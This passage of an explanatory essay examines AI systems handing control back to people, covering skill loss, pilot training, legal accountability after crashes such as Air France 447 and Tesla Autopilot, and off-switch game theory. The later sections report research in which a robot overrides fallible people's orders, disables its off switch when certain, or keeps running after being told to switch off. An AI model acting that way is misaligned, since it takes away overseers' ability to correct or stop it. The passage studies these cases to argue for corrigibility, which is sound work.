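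For programmers, the best evidence from 2026 is a randomised experiment at the AI developer Anthropic. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to complete tasks with a Python library they did not know, and gave half of them access to an AI assistant. On a quiz taken afterwards without AI, the group with access averaged 50 per cent and the other group 67 per cent. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, the skill a person would need to take over faulty code. The group with access finished the tasks about two minutes sooner on average, but the difference was not statistically significant.

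Random assignment makes this stronger evidence of cause than the colonoscopy study, but it concerns learning a skill rather than forgetting one. As with Flight 447, the clearest problem is that people never acquired the skill. The engineers spent about an hour with one library and took the quiz straight away, so nobody knows whether the gap would have lasted. AI users who asked for explanations as well as code tended to score higher than those who let the assistant do the work, but they chose that approach themselves and may already have been keener to learn.

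### Whether training solves the problem

Organisations can respond by training people for the cases automation will hand back. Regulators have encouraged or required such training since Flight 447 and other stall accidents. In 2013 the United States Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. It also adopted a rule requiring simulator practice in recovering from full stalls and other *upsets*, in which an aircraft departs from its intended attitude or speed. The rule took full effect in March 2019. Pilots must also practise flying manually without reliable airspeed readings. In Europe, trainee airline pilots have had to take an upset-recovery course in a real aeroplane since December 2019.

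These rules address gaps that the BEA found. At the time of the accident, simulators could reproduce the approach to a stall but not a full stall, because manufacturers had supplied data only for normal flight. The FAA changed its simulator standards in 2016 to require more realistic stalls.

The evidence that such training works is encouraging but limited. The training clearly helps people perform an exercise they expect. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), Casner, Geven and Williams tested 18 airline pilots on emergencies they regularly practised, including a stall. The pilots responded well when the emergency was presented as it was in training. When it came unexpectedly, their responses were slower or less appropriate, and varied much more. In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (2017), Annemarie Landman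 and colleagues likewise found that 20 pilots followed the recovery steps less closely when a stall surprised them.

This also helps explain a result from the 747 study. Seven of its 16 pilots had at least sometimes practised handling puzzling instrument readings in refresher training, but they did no better than the others on any of the three instrument failures. Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines may rehearse a few familiar failures so narrowly that the practice doesn't carry over to new ones.

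Varied training appears to help more. In a later experiment, *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events* (2018), Landman and colleagues gave two groups of ten pilots practice with aircraft that had become hard to control. One group knew which problems to expect, while the other faced a less predictable mixture. The second group did better in a surprise test with a new problem. The study was small and tested pilots soon after training, so it doesn't show how long the benefit lasts. Accident statistics can't yet settle the matter, because airline crashes of this kind are rare and aircraft changed over the same years.

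Practice on ordinary flights has limits too. In the 747 study, 11 of the 16 pilots said they at least sometimes turned off the autopilot to keep their skills sharp, but only two ever turned off the flight director as well. With the flight director on, the pilot moves the controls while a computer works out which way to move them. This exercises control handling, the skill that lasts best, but little of the thinking that fades. In 2016, the inspector general of the US Department of Transportation found that the FAA lacked a sufficient process for assessing whether pilots kept up their manual flying.

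Bainbridge anticipated much of this. She proposed that operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise in a simulator if that was impractical. She also warned that simulators can't reproduce faults nobody has thought of, so training has to teach general strategies as well as particular responses. She thought a process should shut down automatically if it can stop cheaply and safely. For failures that develop within seconds, she considered a reliable automatic response necessary. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process.

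Better automation makes the training problem harder. After Flight 447 crashed, European regulators required airlines to replace the type of probe it had carried. When probes block less often, there are fewer dangerous handbacks, so fewer pilots have ever dealt with one. Bainbridge called it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. An organisation that relies on people as a backup should therefore test them without warning, on the kinds of problem its system will hand back.

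## Who is accountable after control changes hands

Suppose the treasurer's untrained replacement receives the message about the changed bank details and approves the payment, which goes to a fraudster. His manager will want an explanation, somebody will have to bear the loss, and colleagues may think he was careless. Premise 5 of the handback argument is that the recipient is rightly accountable for the decision. Whether the replacement is rightly accountable depends on the kind of accountability.

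### Answering, paying and deserving blame

A person is *answerable* for a decision if others may demand that they explain it. They are *legally liable* if a court or regulator can make them pay for it or punish them. They are *blameworthy* if they acted badly enough that others may fairly hold it against them.

The replacement is answerable, because he made the choice and can describe what he saw. He may well not be liable, since the law usually makes employers pay for mistakes their staff make at work. If nobody taught him how to check an account number, he hardly deserves blame either. Companies and managers can also be liable or answerable without being to blame. An insurer pays for a crash without having done anything wrong, and a chief executive may have to explain a loss she couldn't have prevented.

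An AI system that stops and hands control to a person can easily make that person answerable, as long as its message reaches them and they make the decision. Legislators and courts determine who is liable. Blame depends on facts about the person and the situation, so a designer can't make someone blameworthy by sending them a notification.

Philosophers commonly set two conditions on blame, both going back to Aristotle. The *control condition* requires that the person could have affected what happened. The *knowledge condition* requires that they knew what they were doing, or should have known. The pilots of Comair Flight 3272, whose aircraft rolled most of the way upside down in under two seconds, had almost no control. The copilots of Air France Flight 447 had more than four minutes at the controls, but their displays never clearly showed that the airspeed readings had failed, so it is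 doubtful that they met the knowledge condition.

People can still deserve blame if they caused their own incapacity. The BlueCruise driver in Philadelphia was in no state to respond to a takeover request, but she had chosen to drive after drinking. The sober driver in San Antonio is a harder case because his inattention was partly his own doing and partly a predictable effect of a system that kept classifying him as attentive.

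### Too little blame, or blame in the wrong place

We normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does because they can predict and control it. Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that if a machine learns and changes its behaviour as it operates, its maker may be unable to predict what it will do and its operator may be unable to intervene. He concluded that there may then be nobody we can justly hold responsible. Some philosophers deny that this gap exists. A company that releases an unpredictable machine usually knows it is unpredictable, and we can blame the company for taking the risk.

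A handback puts a person in charge of the next decision, whatever the machine has learned, but it can fairly close the accountability gap only if that person meets the conditions for blame. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that a human operator with little real control over an automated system may absorb the blame and so protect the technology and its maker, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples include Flight 447 and the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve had stuck open but a control panel light suggested to the operators that it was closed.

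An organisation that worries about Matthias's gap can therefore make things worse by appointing somebody to fill it.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) proposed a standard for *meaningful human control* that doesn't depend on who is operating the system. Under their *tracking* condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. The Cruise taxi in San Francisco failed this condition when it pulled over with a woman underneath, which nobody at Cruise wanted it to do. Under their *tracing* condition, the outcome must be traceable to at least one person involved in the system's design or use who understands both what it can do and that others may justly hold them responsible for its effects.

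The person who understands the system well enough to satisfy the tracing condition may not be the person who receives control. Ford's engineers knew that BlueCruise would not reliably slow for a stationary car at motorway speed, but an ordinary owner might not have. Handing control back to such an owner puts a person in control without adding anyone who understands the system. Under this standard, a human hand on the wheel is therefore weak evidence of human control. The standard doesn't specify how much understanding is enough, and an outcome may trace back to several people who each understood a part, so it doesn't settle how a court should divide responsibility.

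### Flight 447 and the companies behind the crew

The pilots who took control of Flight 447 died, so only the companies could stand trial. French judges took 17 years to reach the current result. Investigating judges dismissed the case in 2019, the appeal court sent it to trial in 2021, and the trial court acquitted Airbus and Air France in April 2023. On 21 May 2026, the appeal court convicted both of involuntary manslaughter and fined each €225,000, the maximum. These dates come from a fact sheet by the Cour d'appel de Paris (2026).

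The courts differed mainly over causation. Boursorama's *Crash du Rio-Paris* (2026) reports that the 2023 court found imprudence and negligence but no certain causal link to the crash, though it recognised the companies' civil liability. The appeal judges said the trial court had ignored the chain of causes within which the pilots acted.

The Cour d'appel de Paris' *Les fautes retenues* (2026) lists the faults in this chain. Airbus had not given crews a general message explaining the failure in its first seconds, and had not introduced a stall-recovery procedure before the accident. It had been slow to warn airlines, and had kept the failure in the "major" category when a more serious rating would have allowed the aircraft to be grounded. Air France had trained its pilots inadequately and had failed to learn from similar incidents its crews reported in 2008 and 2009. The judges rejected Airbus's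 argument that the pilots' errors alone caused the crash.

According to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026), the court held the companies "solely and entirely responsible", though it described each fault as contributing "indirectly but certainly" to the deaths. French criminal law allows this because ordinary negligence is enough to convict a company that contributes indirectly to a death, while an individual must have committed a serious fault. The presiding judge did not rule out errors by the pilots, but said they had gone "as far as their abilities allowed, and nothing can be held against them".

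Thirteen earlier crews lost their airspeed readings in similar aircraft and survived, so what the pilots did on Flight 447 probably made a difference, and it is hard to attribute the crash solely to other causes. That doesn't make the pilots blameworthy, because their training and displays had left them badly placed to choose well. The French pilots' union, quoted by AP, made the more modest claim that it would be unacceptable to place responsibility "solely on the pilots".

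The convictions are not final. Boursorama's *France-Condamnées en appel pour le crash Rio-Paris* reports that both companies have appealed to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for such cases, which reviews points of law and does not appear to have ruled yet. Airbus stresses in *AF447 Flight* (2026) that the judgment contradicts both the 2019 dismissal and the 2023 acquittal. A lawyer for the families told Reuters that another full trial was possible, according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026). The same article puts each fine at a few minutes of the company's revenue, so if the conviction makes either company more careful, the reason will probably be damage to its reputation.

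### Tempe and the operator

Criminal responsibility for Elaine Herzberg's death in Tempe fell on the person in the driver's seat. In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber. In 2020 a grand jury indicted the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks of the crash.

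Many people cite this case as an example of a moral crumple zone, and it partly fits. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking and stopped putting a second employee in each car, and its software gave no useful alert. Vasquez's lawyer told the court that Uber should share the blame. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash, but also listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators as contributing factors.

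Still, Vasquez met the conditions for blame better than the pilots of Flight 447 did. Uber was paying her to watch the road, she knew that, and an attentive operator would probably have avoided the collision or made it less severe. But it was unfair that only she faced criminal punishment for a failure that Uber had made more likely and more dangerous. The outcome is also weak evidence of how a court would have divided the blame between her and Uber, because she pleaded guilty without a trial and the decision not to prosecute Uber wasn't a finding of innocence.

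### Benavides and a divided verdict

A jury in a civil case can split responsibility by percentage. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran through a junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, killing Naibel Benavides, who was standing beside it, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

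McGee had been using Autopilot on a road Tesla had not designed it for, and he had pressed the accelerator to go faster. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* explains that a driver who ignored the car's warnings received a "strikeout", which disabled Autopilot, but only until the driver shifted into park and back into drive. McGee received 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car, including one on the drive that ended in the crash. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have prevented the use of Autopilot on such roads and done more to make drivers pay attention. One of their experts thought a longer lockout would have prevented the crash, but Tesla dismissed this as speculation.

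In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. Tesla's share of the compensatory damages was more than $42 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had already settled.

Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) points out that Tesla would usually have won with the same percentages of fault if the driver had sued. Most American states award nothing to a plaintiff who bears most of the fault. A manufacturer found one-third responsible can therefore owe hundreds of millions of dollars when a bystander dies but nothing when the driver dies, and the driver has been the victim in most fatal Autopilot crashes.

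The judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. In September the plaintiffs argued there that the jury had heard enough to conclude that Tesla misled McGee about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November Tesla was still blaming the driver's recklessness (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The court does not appear to have ruled.

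Of these three cases, only Flight 447 involved a real handback followed by a takeover. Vasquez and McGee were supervising systems that never usefully prompted them to take over. The cases arose under different laws and are well known partly because their outcomes were unusual, so they don't show how often courts blame the person who receives control. But they do show that a court may look well beyond whoever had control at the end. The jury assigned Tesla a third of the fault even though McGee's foot was on the accelerator.

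### When responsibility returns under British law

Courts assign responsibility after harm has occurred, but the British Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* sets out in advance when the person in a self-driving car stops being responsible for how it drives and when they become responsible again. The Act applies only to cars that the government has authorised as self-driving. Drivers using assistance systems such as Autopilot or BlueCruise stay responsible throughout.

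While an authorised car drives itself, the person in a position to take control is the *user-in-charge*. They don't have to watch the road, but they must be awake, fit to drive and in the driving seat, and may not use a mobile phone. They can't be prosecuted for offences arising from the way the car drives. Instead, a company called the *authorised self-driving entity* is responsible for the car's driving, and regulators can penalise the company.

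The immunity can end after the car issues a transition demand.

| Situation | Position of the user-in-charge |
|---|---|
| The car has made no demand | Immune |
| The period is running and the user has not taken over | Still immune |
| The user takes over | Responsible as a driver, but still immune for the results of what the car did earlier if they then drive as well as a careful and competent driver could in the circumstances |
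| The period ends and the user has not taken over | No longer immune, unless the offence results from the car failing to deal safely with the missed takeover |

The third row matters most for a late handback. Suppose the car enters a bend too fast and the user takes over halfway round. If the car leaves the road even though the user drives reasonably, the user has committed no driving offence. The words "in the circumstances" may also protect someone who has had only a few seconds to understand the traffic, though courts have not yet interpreted the phrase.

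The user becomes responsible again at the end of the handover period only if the car's demand to take control was proper. So far as it considers reasonably practicable, the government must set requirements that ensure every lawful user, including those with disabilities, can perceive a demand. The period must be long enough for the user to prepare and take over, and the car must drive safely in the meantime. The car must also signal when the period ends and cope safely if nobody responds. According to the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024), a driver who has received a proper demand "is responsible for the outcome of not taking back control".

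This design writes the premises about a safe state, reach and time into law. It handles competence less well, because it relies on the user being qualified and fit to drive but doesn't test whether they are in practice. A general deadline that suits most users may also be too short for someone like the slowest driver in the Southampton experiment. That driver would lose the immunity but would not automatically be guilty, since the prosecution would still have to prove an offence such as careless driving.

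A defendant who claims the immunity must prove that they were the user-in-charge and that no proper demand had expired. But if they produce enough evidence to suggest that the car mishandled a missed takeover, the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that it did not. Much of that evidence will be in the car's records.

Drivers can't yet rely on the Act's sections on immunity, which were not in force when it passed. In June 2025 the government said it planned to implement the full framework in the second half of 2027.

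### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places duties on organisations and doesn't specify when responsibility moves. Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to "a halt in a safe state". A person chooses this kind of stop, whereas in a handback the system stops by itself, but requiring a safe state addresses the same concern about whether any decision remains open.

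Article 26 requires the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. An employer that uses AI to screen job applicants would not comply if it sent doubtful cases to a trainee who isn't allowed to overrule the software. Breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

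These articles don't apply yet either. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. They don't apply directly to cars and aircraft, which have their own EU safety laws, and they wouldn't normally cover software that pays invoices.

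### The organisation that was accountable all along

Both laws suggest a defence of premise 5 that doesn't depend on the individual recipient. The treasurer's replacement may be untrained and a remote assistant may be overwhelmed, but each works for an organisation that chose the system, wrote the procedures and can pay compensation. Shavit and colleagues likewise allowed the accountable party to be a corporation. On this view, a stop gives the decision to an accountable party even if the recipient is unable to handle it well, because the organisation is accountable.

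The trouble with this defence is that the company was already accountable before the stop, so the stop can't have returned accountability to it. If the software had paid the fraudster without asking, the company would have lost the money and had to explain why, just as it does if the software stops and the replacement pays the fraudster.

This reply is correct but incomplete, because a stop may affect what the company can explain. If an employee considers this particular payment, the company can give a reason for the decision itself, as well as for trusting the software in general. The stop also gives the company a chance to prevent a loss instead of only answering for it afterwards. But these benefits come from having a capable person look at the payment in time, which premises 2 to 4 already require. If the replacement approves whatever the software sends him, the company gains little beyond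 his signature.

The reply also assumes that control stays within one organisation. When a car hands control to its owner, the decision passes from a manufacturer's product to a private individual, and responsibility may pass with it. A stop can then change who is accountable, but this does little to support premise 5, because the new holder may be much less able than the old one to prevent the harm. British law addresses this by requiring a proper demand to take control before the user loses immunity.

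Moving responsibility in this way can also weaken the incentive to design good handbacks. In a hypothetical case, a defect will cause $100 million of harm and would cost $50 million to fix. A manufacturer that must pay for all the harm will fix the defect, but one that expects to pay for only 33 per cent saves money by leaving it, unless punitive damages or a regulator change the calculation. People who value accountability for its effect on outcomes should therefore want the organisation to remain mostly accountable after a handback.

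### Responsibility that passes only with real control

*The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) proposes as a general rule that responsibility should pass to a person who re-enters a decision only if that person has regained the capacity to control it. Otherwise, responsibility stays shared with the developers, the deployers and those who authorised the system. The paper cites Elish's crumple zone as the result to avoid. Without this condition, a system could erode someone's skill and then hand them full responsibility just when they most needed that skill.

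They divide capacity into a person's present readiness to think for themselves, which changes over minutes or hours, and the underlying skill, which takes weeks to years to build or lose. A period without output from the AI may restore readiness but can't restore skill. The copilots of Flight 447 would have lacked both, so under this rule responsibility would have stayed with others, which is close to what the Paris appeal court decided.

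The proposal gives organisations a good incentive to maintain their staff's skills, because they remain responsible if they let those skills fade. Margondai and colleagues want deployers to monitor those skills over time, and want investigators to check after an incident whether the person could really have taken control. They criticise existing mandates, including the EU's, for requiring a human without specifying the conditions for that human's competence. This criticism is only partly right, because Article 26 does require competence and training, though it sets no test for them.

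Their own theory doesn't include a test yet. They acknowledge that finding a workable measure of restored capacity is an open problem, and that no intervention has been shown to prevent the long-term loss of skill. They also have in mind a person who chooses to take back control and has time to pause, unlike a pilot whose autopilot disconnects.

The rule also needs an exception for people who cause their own incapacity. Read literally, it would excuse the drunk driver in Philadelphia, because she never had the capacity to take control. A better version would assign responsibility according to why the recipient was unable to cope. If the cause was the system's design, poor training or too little warning, responsibility should stay with the organisation. If the recipient had fair notice of the job and made themselves unfit for it, they should share responsibility, but the organisation should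 still answer for any failure to plan for such people.

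## The case for deferring to people who make mistakes

If people often take over too late or badly, as in the accidents described so far, an AI system could instead keep control whenever it expects to do better than they would. The opposite policy is *deference*, in which the system lets a person decide even though it could have acted on its own judgement. Deference is much harder to defend when the person is often wrong than when they are reliable.

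### The right to decide badly

Suppose a retired man tells the software that manages his savings to sell his shares and buy a boat. The software predicts, correctly, that he will regret it within two years. It may ask whether he is sure, but it should then do as he says, because the money and the retirement are his. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person's own way of arranging his life is best because it is his own, even if some other way would be better in itself. This is the legitimacy version of the handback argument. The record of failed takeovers does little to weaken it, because it doesn't depend on people deciding well.

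An official's right to decide can have a different basis, which is accountability to the public. A planning officer who refuses permission for a house may be making a mistake, but an elected council appointed her and the applicant can appeal. If software overrules her because it predicts better results, voters can't remove it and the applicant may have nobody to appeal to.

Both reasons are weaker for driving and flying. People may take large risks with their own money, but nobody has a right to decide badly about braking for a pedestrian. An airline captain has authority largely for the sake of the passengers, so respect for that authority is a poor reason to prefer the captain's decision when it is worse. The legitimacy defence is therefore strongest for things like spending and medical treatment, and weakest for driving and flying, where most of the evidence about takeovers comes from.

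A right to decide is also of little use to someone who cannot exercise it. In England and Wales, under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, an unwise decision does not by itself show that a person lacks the capacity to decide. But a person does lack capacity if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it or communicate a choice. The pilots of Comair Flight 3272 had no such impairment, but the autopilot left them under two seconds to decide, and they could hardly have understood or weighed anything in that time.

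The Act also requires others to take all practicable steps to help a person decide before treating them as unable to. By the same reasoning, anyone who values people's right to decide should want an AI system to warn people early, explain the problem and keep the situation stable while they think.

If there won't be time for that, people can decide beforehand. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes a shift from operating a machine to supervising it, in which the person plans the task, configures the agent, watches for deviations and intervenes if necessary. A human employee picks up a manager's expectations through training and conversation, but with an AI agent, the paper argues, the manager has to state the reasons behind the task in advance, in a form the agent can follow and the manager can inspect later. The retired man could tell his software never to sell more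 than a tenth of his shares in a day, and that rule would still express his decision if the market crashed while he was asleep. But he may not have foreseen the crash, and might have wanted something else if he had.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) tries to build a similar concern into the system's own objective, which is to preserve people's power to achieve a range of possible goals. In the paper's model, human error gives the system a reason to ask for confirmation. The system also has a reason to make binding commitments about its future behaviour, because people can plan better when they know how it will respond.

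### The Off-Switch Game

The outcome version of the argument holds only if asking a fallible person leads to better results. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), the best-known attempt to work out when it does, uses a simple mathematical model.

The game has two players, a human and a robot. The robot is considering an action worth *U* to the human, where *U* may be positive or negative. The human knows *U*, at least well enough to act on it, while the robot has only a probability distribution over *U*. The robot aims to get the human as much value as it can, so both players receive the same payoff.

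The robot moves first. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the robot off.

| Robot's move | Payoff if the human would allow the action | Payoff if the human would switch the robot off |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | *U* | *U* |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Propose the action and wait | *U* | 0 |

A rational human allows the action if *U* is at least zero and otherwise switches the robot off. Waiting then gives the same result as acting when the action is good, and zero instead of a loss when it is bad. Waiting is also at least as good as switching off, because the human allows only actions that do no harm. It is therefore better on average than either alternative if the robot thinks the action might be good and might be bad.

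*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates this with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A software assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for its owner, Alice. As far as it knows, the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks, Alice has a 60 per cent chance of approving, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18 on average.

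The advantage of asking shrinks as the assistant becomes more confident. If the range is −10 to 90, Alice will want the hotel nine times in ten. Booking is then worth 40 and asking 40.5, so even a slight drawback to asking would make booking the better choice. Neth points out that the assistant may also mishear a yes as a no, or the reverse. With these numbers, asking is worse than booking once the chance of mishearing exceeds about 1.2 per cent.

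### How human error weakens the result

The proof requires the human's choice to carry information about *U*. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the human with a switch that lightning might trip at random. Waiting for lightning is never better than the better of the robot's other two options, because lightning is as likely to stop a good action as a bad one. People can make some mistakes and still be worth deferring to, as long as their decisions follow the action's value closely enough.

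To study error, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed a human who mostly makes mistakes when little is at stake. The human's chance of allowing the action is

1 / (1 + exp(−*U* / *β*)),

where a larger *β* means a less reliable human. With *β* set at 5, the human wrongly blocks an action worth 10 about 12 per cent of the time, but wrongly allows one worth −20 less than 2 per cent of the time.

If the robot's uncertainty about *U* follows a normal distribution with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the advantage of waiting over the robot's best alternative is

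*σ*² × *r* − |*μ*| × *c*.

Here *r* is the average rate at which the human's chance of allowing the action rises with its value, and *c* is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of the human's information, which is larger when the robot is more uncertain. The second is the value that would be lost if the same number of corrections were made at random. Waiting is worthwhile only when the first term is larger.

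The robot should therefore not always wait. In the paper's example, a self-driving car is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. The car is fairly sure what it should do, and the toddler would probably press the button for no good reason.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a robot that is too uncertain asks the human so often that it is of little use. But the robot needs some uncertainty because, according to *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), a robot with none will disable its off switch if the human is imperfectly rational.

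The assumption that people err mainly on unimportant decisions is too generous for the cases this field studies. The crew of Flight 447 made serious mistakes when the lives of everyone on board were at stake. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) makes the simpler assumption that the human decides rationally with a fixed probability, whatever the stakes. That is also arbitrary, but it at least allows for serious mistakes.

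### When the stop itself costs something

Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting without asking is worth 6 − 8 = −2 on average.

Now suppose the system asks a person who errs with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. The person approves a good action with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*, so asking is worth

0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 20 = 6 − 14*e*.

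Asking a perfect judge is worth 6, and asking someone who is wrong two times in five is still worth 0.4, slightly more than the zero the system gets by doing nothing. This is a strong argument for asking fallible people, as long as the system can wait safely.

But a halt may lose some value *k*, whether or not anybody answers. Asking is then worth 6 − 14*e* − *k*, and a halt that nobody answers is worth −*k*.

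| What the system does | Value if halting is free (*k* = 0) | Value if halting costs 4 (*k* = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Acts without asking | −2 | −2 |
| Halts, and nobody answers | 0 | −4 |
| Asks someone who is always right | 6 | 2 |
| Asks someone who errs one time in five | 3.2 | −0.8 |
| Asks someone who errs two times in five | 0.4 | −3.6 |

An unanswered halt is better than acting if halting carries no penalty, but worse if it carries a penalty of 4. With that penalty, asking is better than acting only if *e* is below about 0.29, assuming somebody answers. If the person might not answer, the chance of a response must be above 43 per cent for the halt to be worthwhile when they err one time in ten, and above 62.5 per cent when they err one time in five.

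The original game leaves out the harm that waiting can cause. An action has the same payoff whether it is taken at once or after the human approves it, so the model assumes part of premise 1, that the situation will not get worse while the person decides. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assign a payoff of zero to switching off, "without loss of generality". This is mathematically valid, because only differences between payoffs matter and any outcome can serve as the zero point. But it is easy to read zero as "harmless", and stopping a car in a live motorway lane is dangerous.

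Later work relaxes these assumptions one at a time. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give inaction its own payoff, which can vary with the circumstances, but still assume that waiting for the human doesn't lower the payoff. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, assume that asking the human does lower it. Their household robot would be almost useless if it checked with its owner before picking up each mug, so it should sometimes act on an uncertain guess. They also show that repeated decisions change the result. A robot that is told to switch off after its first proposal, with 99 rounds left, has a reason to stay on and try another. In their model, letting the human answer "wait" solves this, because the human can then reject a proposal without shutting the robot down.

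### A system that judges its own supervisors

These calculations require knowing the chance of error and how much would be lost by halting. In practice, the system would often have to estimate both itself. If it keeps control whenever it judges people unready, its deference depends on the judgement that people are supposed to check.

In the example with a halting cost of 4, suppose the person errs one time in ten. Asking is worth 0.6, so the system should ask. But if it wrongly puts the person's error rate at 35 per cent, it will calculate that asking is worth −2.9 and go ahead without asking, at an average loss of 2. The same happens if it is right about the person's error rate but thinks the action has a 90 per cent chance of being good. The overconfidence that makes the action dangerous then also leads the system to skip the check.

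The Cruise robotaxi did something similar when it misclassified the collision and so pulled over without waiting for its remote staff. Ford's BlueCruise made the opposite mistake by relying too much on a distracted driver.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies what a robot gains by overriding orders. In the paper's setup, a person repeatedly gives orders and the robot uses them to learn what the person wants. If an ideal robot models the person correctly, it does at least as well as one that always obeys, and better whenever the person is less than perfectly rational. In the long run it gains most from overriding the people who make the most mistakes, although it takes longer to learn what they want.

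The gain depends on the robot having a correct model of what the person cares about. Travel software that considers only price and journey time, for example, cannot represent a user's fear of flying. If the user keeps choosing the train, the software treats each choice as a mistake and eventually books a flight. Milli and colleagues found that a robot whose model omits something the person cares about obeys less than it should, and may do worse than if it always obeyed. They call the resulting loss "rebellion regret". A model that includes irrelevant considerations makes the robot more obedient, and the robot still does better than one that always obeys.

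They recommend that designers err on the side of obedience for now. They also suggest treating early disobedience as a warning sign. One of the learning methods they tested should almost always lead the robot to follow a person's first order. If a robot using this method would disobey that early, its model is probably missing something, and it should obey.

More learning doesn't necessarily solve the problem. "The Off-Switch Game" implies that a robot with nothing left to learn about a person's wishes has no reason to ask. This is harmless if the robot has learned them correctly. But in an example from Freedman and Gleave, a robot convinced that you love vanilla ice cream may not believe you when you ask for chocolate.

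Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, therefore argues that a system should accept human correction even if its own code contains errors. MIRI, the research institute that published his work, summarises the argument in its announcement, *New paper*, by saying that obedience to a shutdown command should rest on weak assumptions, such as the correctness of one small verified module, rather than on the system's whole model. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes one way to build such a system, which is to make deference a separate goal that ranks ahead of the task, so that the prospect of doing the task better can't outweigh it. The paper also proves a limit on the chance of a safety violation when the system has learned its goals with a small error, though the proof can't guarantee that the error is small.

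The reply to this defence is that ignoring the information a system has about people can be dangerous too. A car that detects a sleeping driver shouldn't hand over the wheel simply because a rule requires it to defer. It is better to limit what the system may do with its judgement. If the driver seems to be asleep, the car may carry out a fallback that people approved beforehand, such as driving to the hard shoulder, while it keeps trying to wake the driver. It may not treat the driver's sleep as permission to finish the journey. If the car is wrong about the driver being asleep, the result is an unnecessary stop at the roadside.

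### Errors that the system cannot see

A person can be worth consulting even if the system is more accurate overall. In a hypothetical example, software makes five errors in 100 decisions and a person working alone makes ten. If the person reviews the software's decisions, stops three of the five errors and wrongly blocks one good decision, the total falls to three. This benefit depends on the person noticing the software's errors, so a reviewer who misses the same errors adds nothing.

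Garber and colleagues built a small game in which a person and an AI assistant each know something the other doesn't. The assistant has code that will delete unwanted files, but the code works with only one of two versions of the person's operating system. The person knows which version the computer has, and the assistant knows which version the code works with. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth zero.

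| Operating system | Value of running older code | Value of running newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant never asks, it can average at most 0.5. If it always asks but can't describe the code, the person should say yes only on version 2.0, and the average is 1. The best policy is to run older code at once and ask about newer code, which averages 1.75. So always deferring is better than never asking, but it is not the best policy here, even though the person is perfectly rational.

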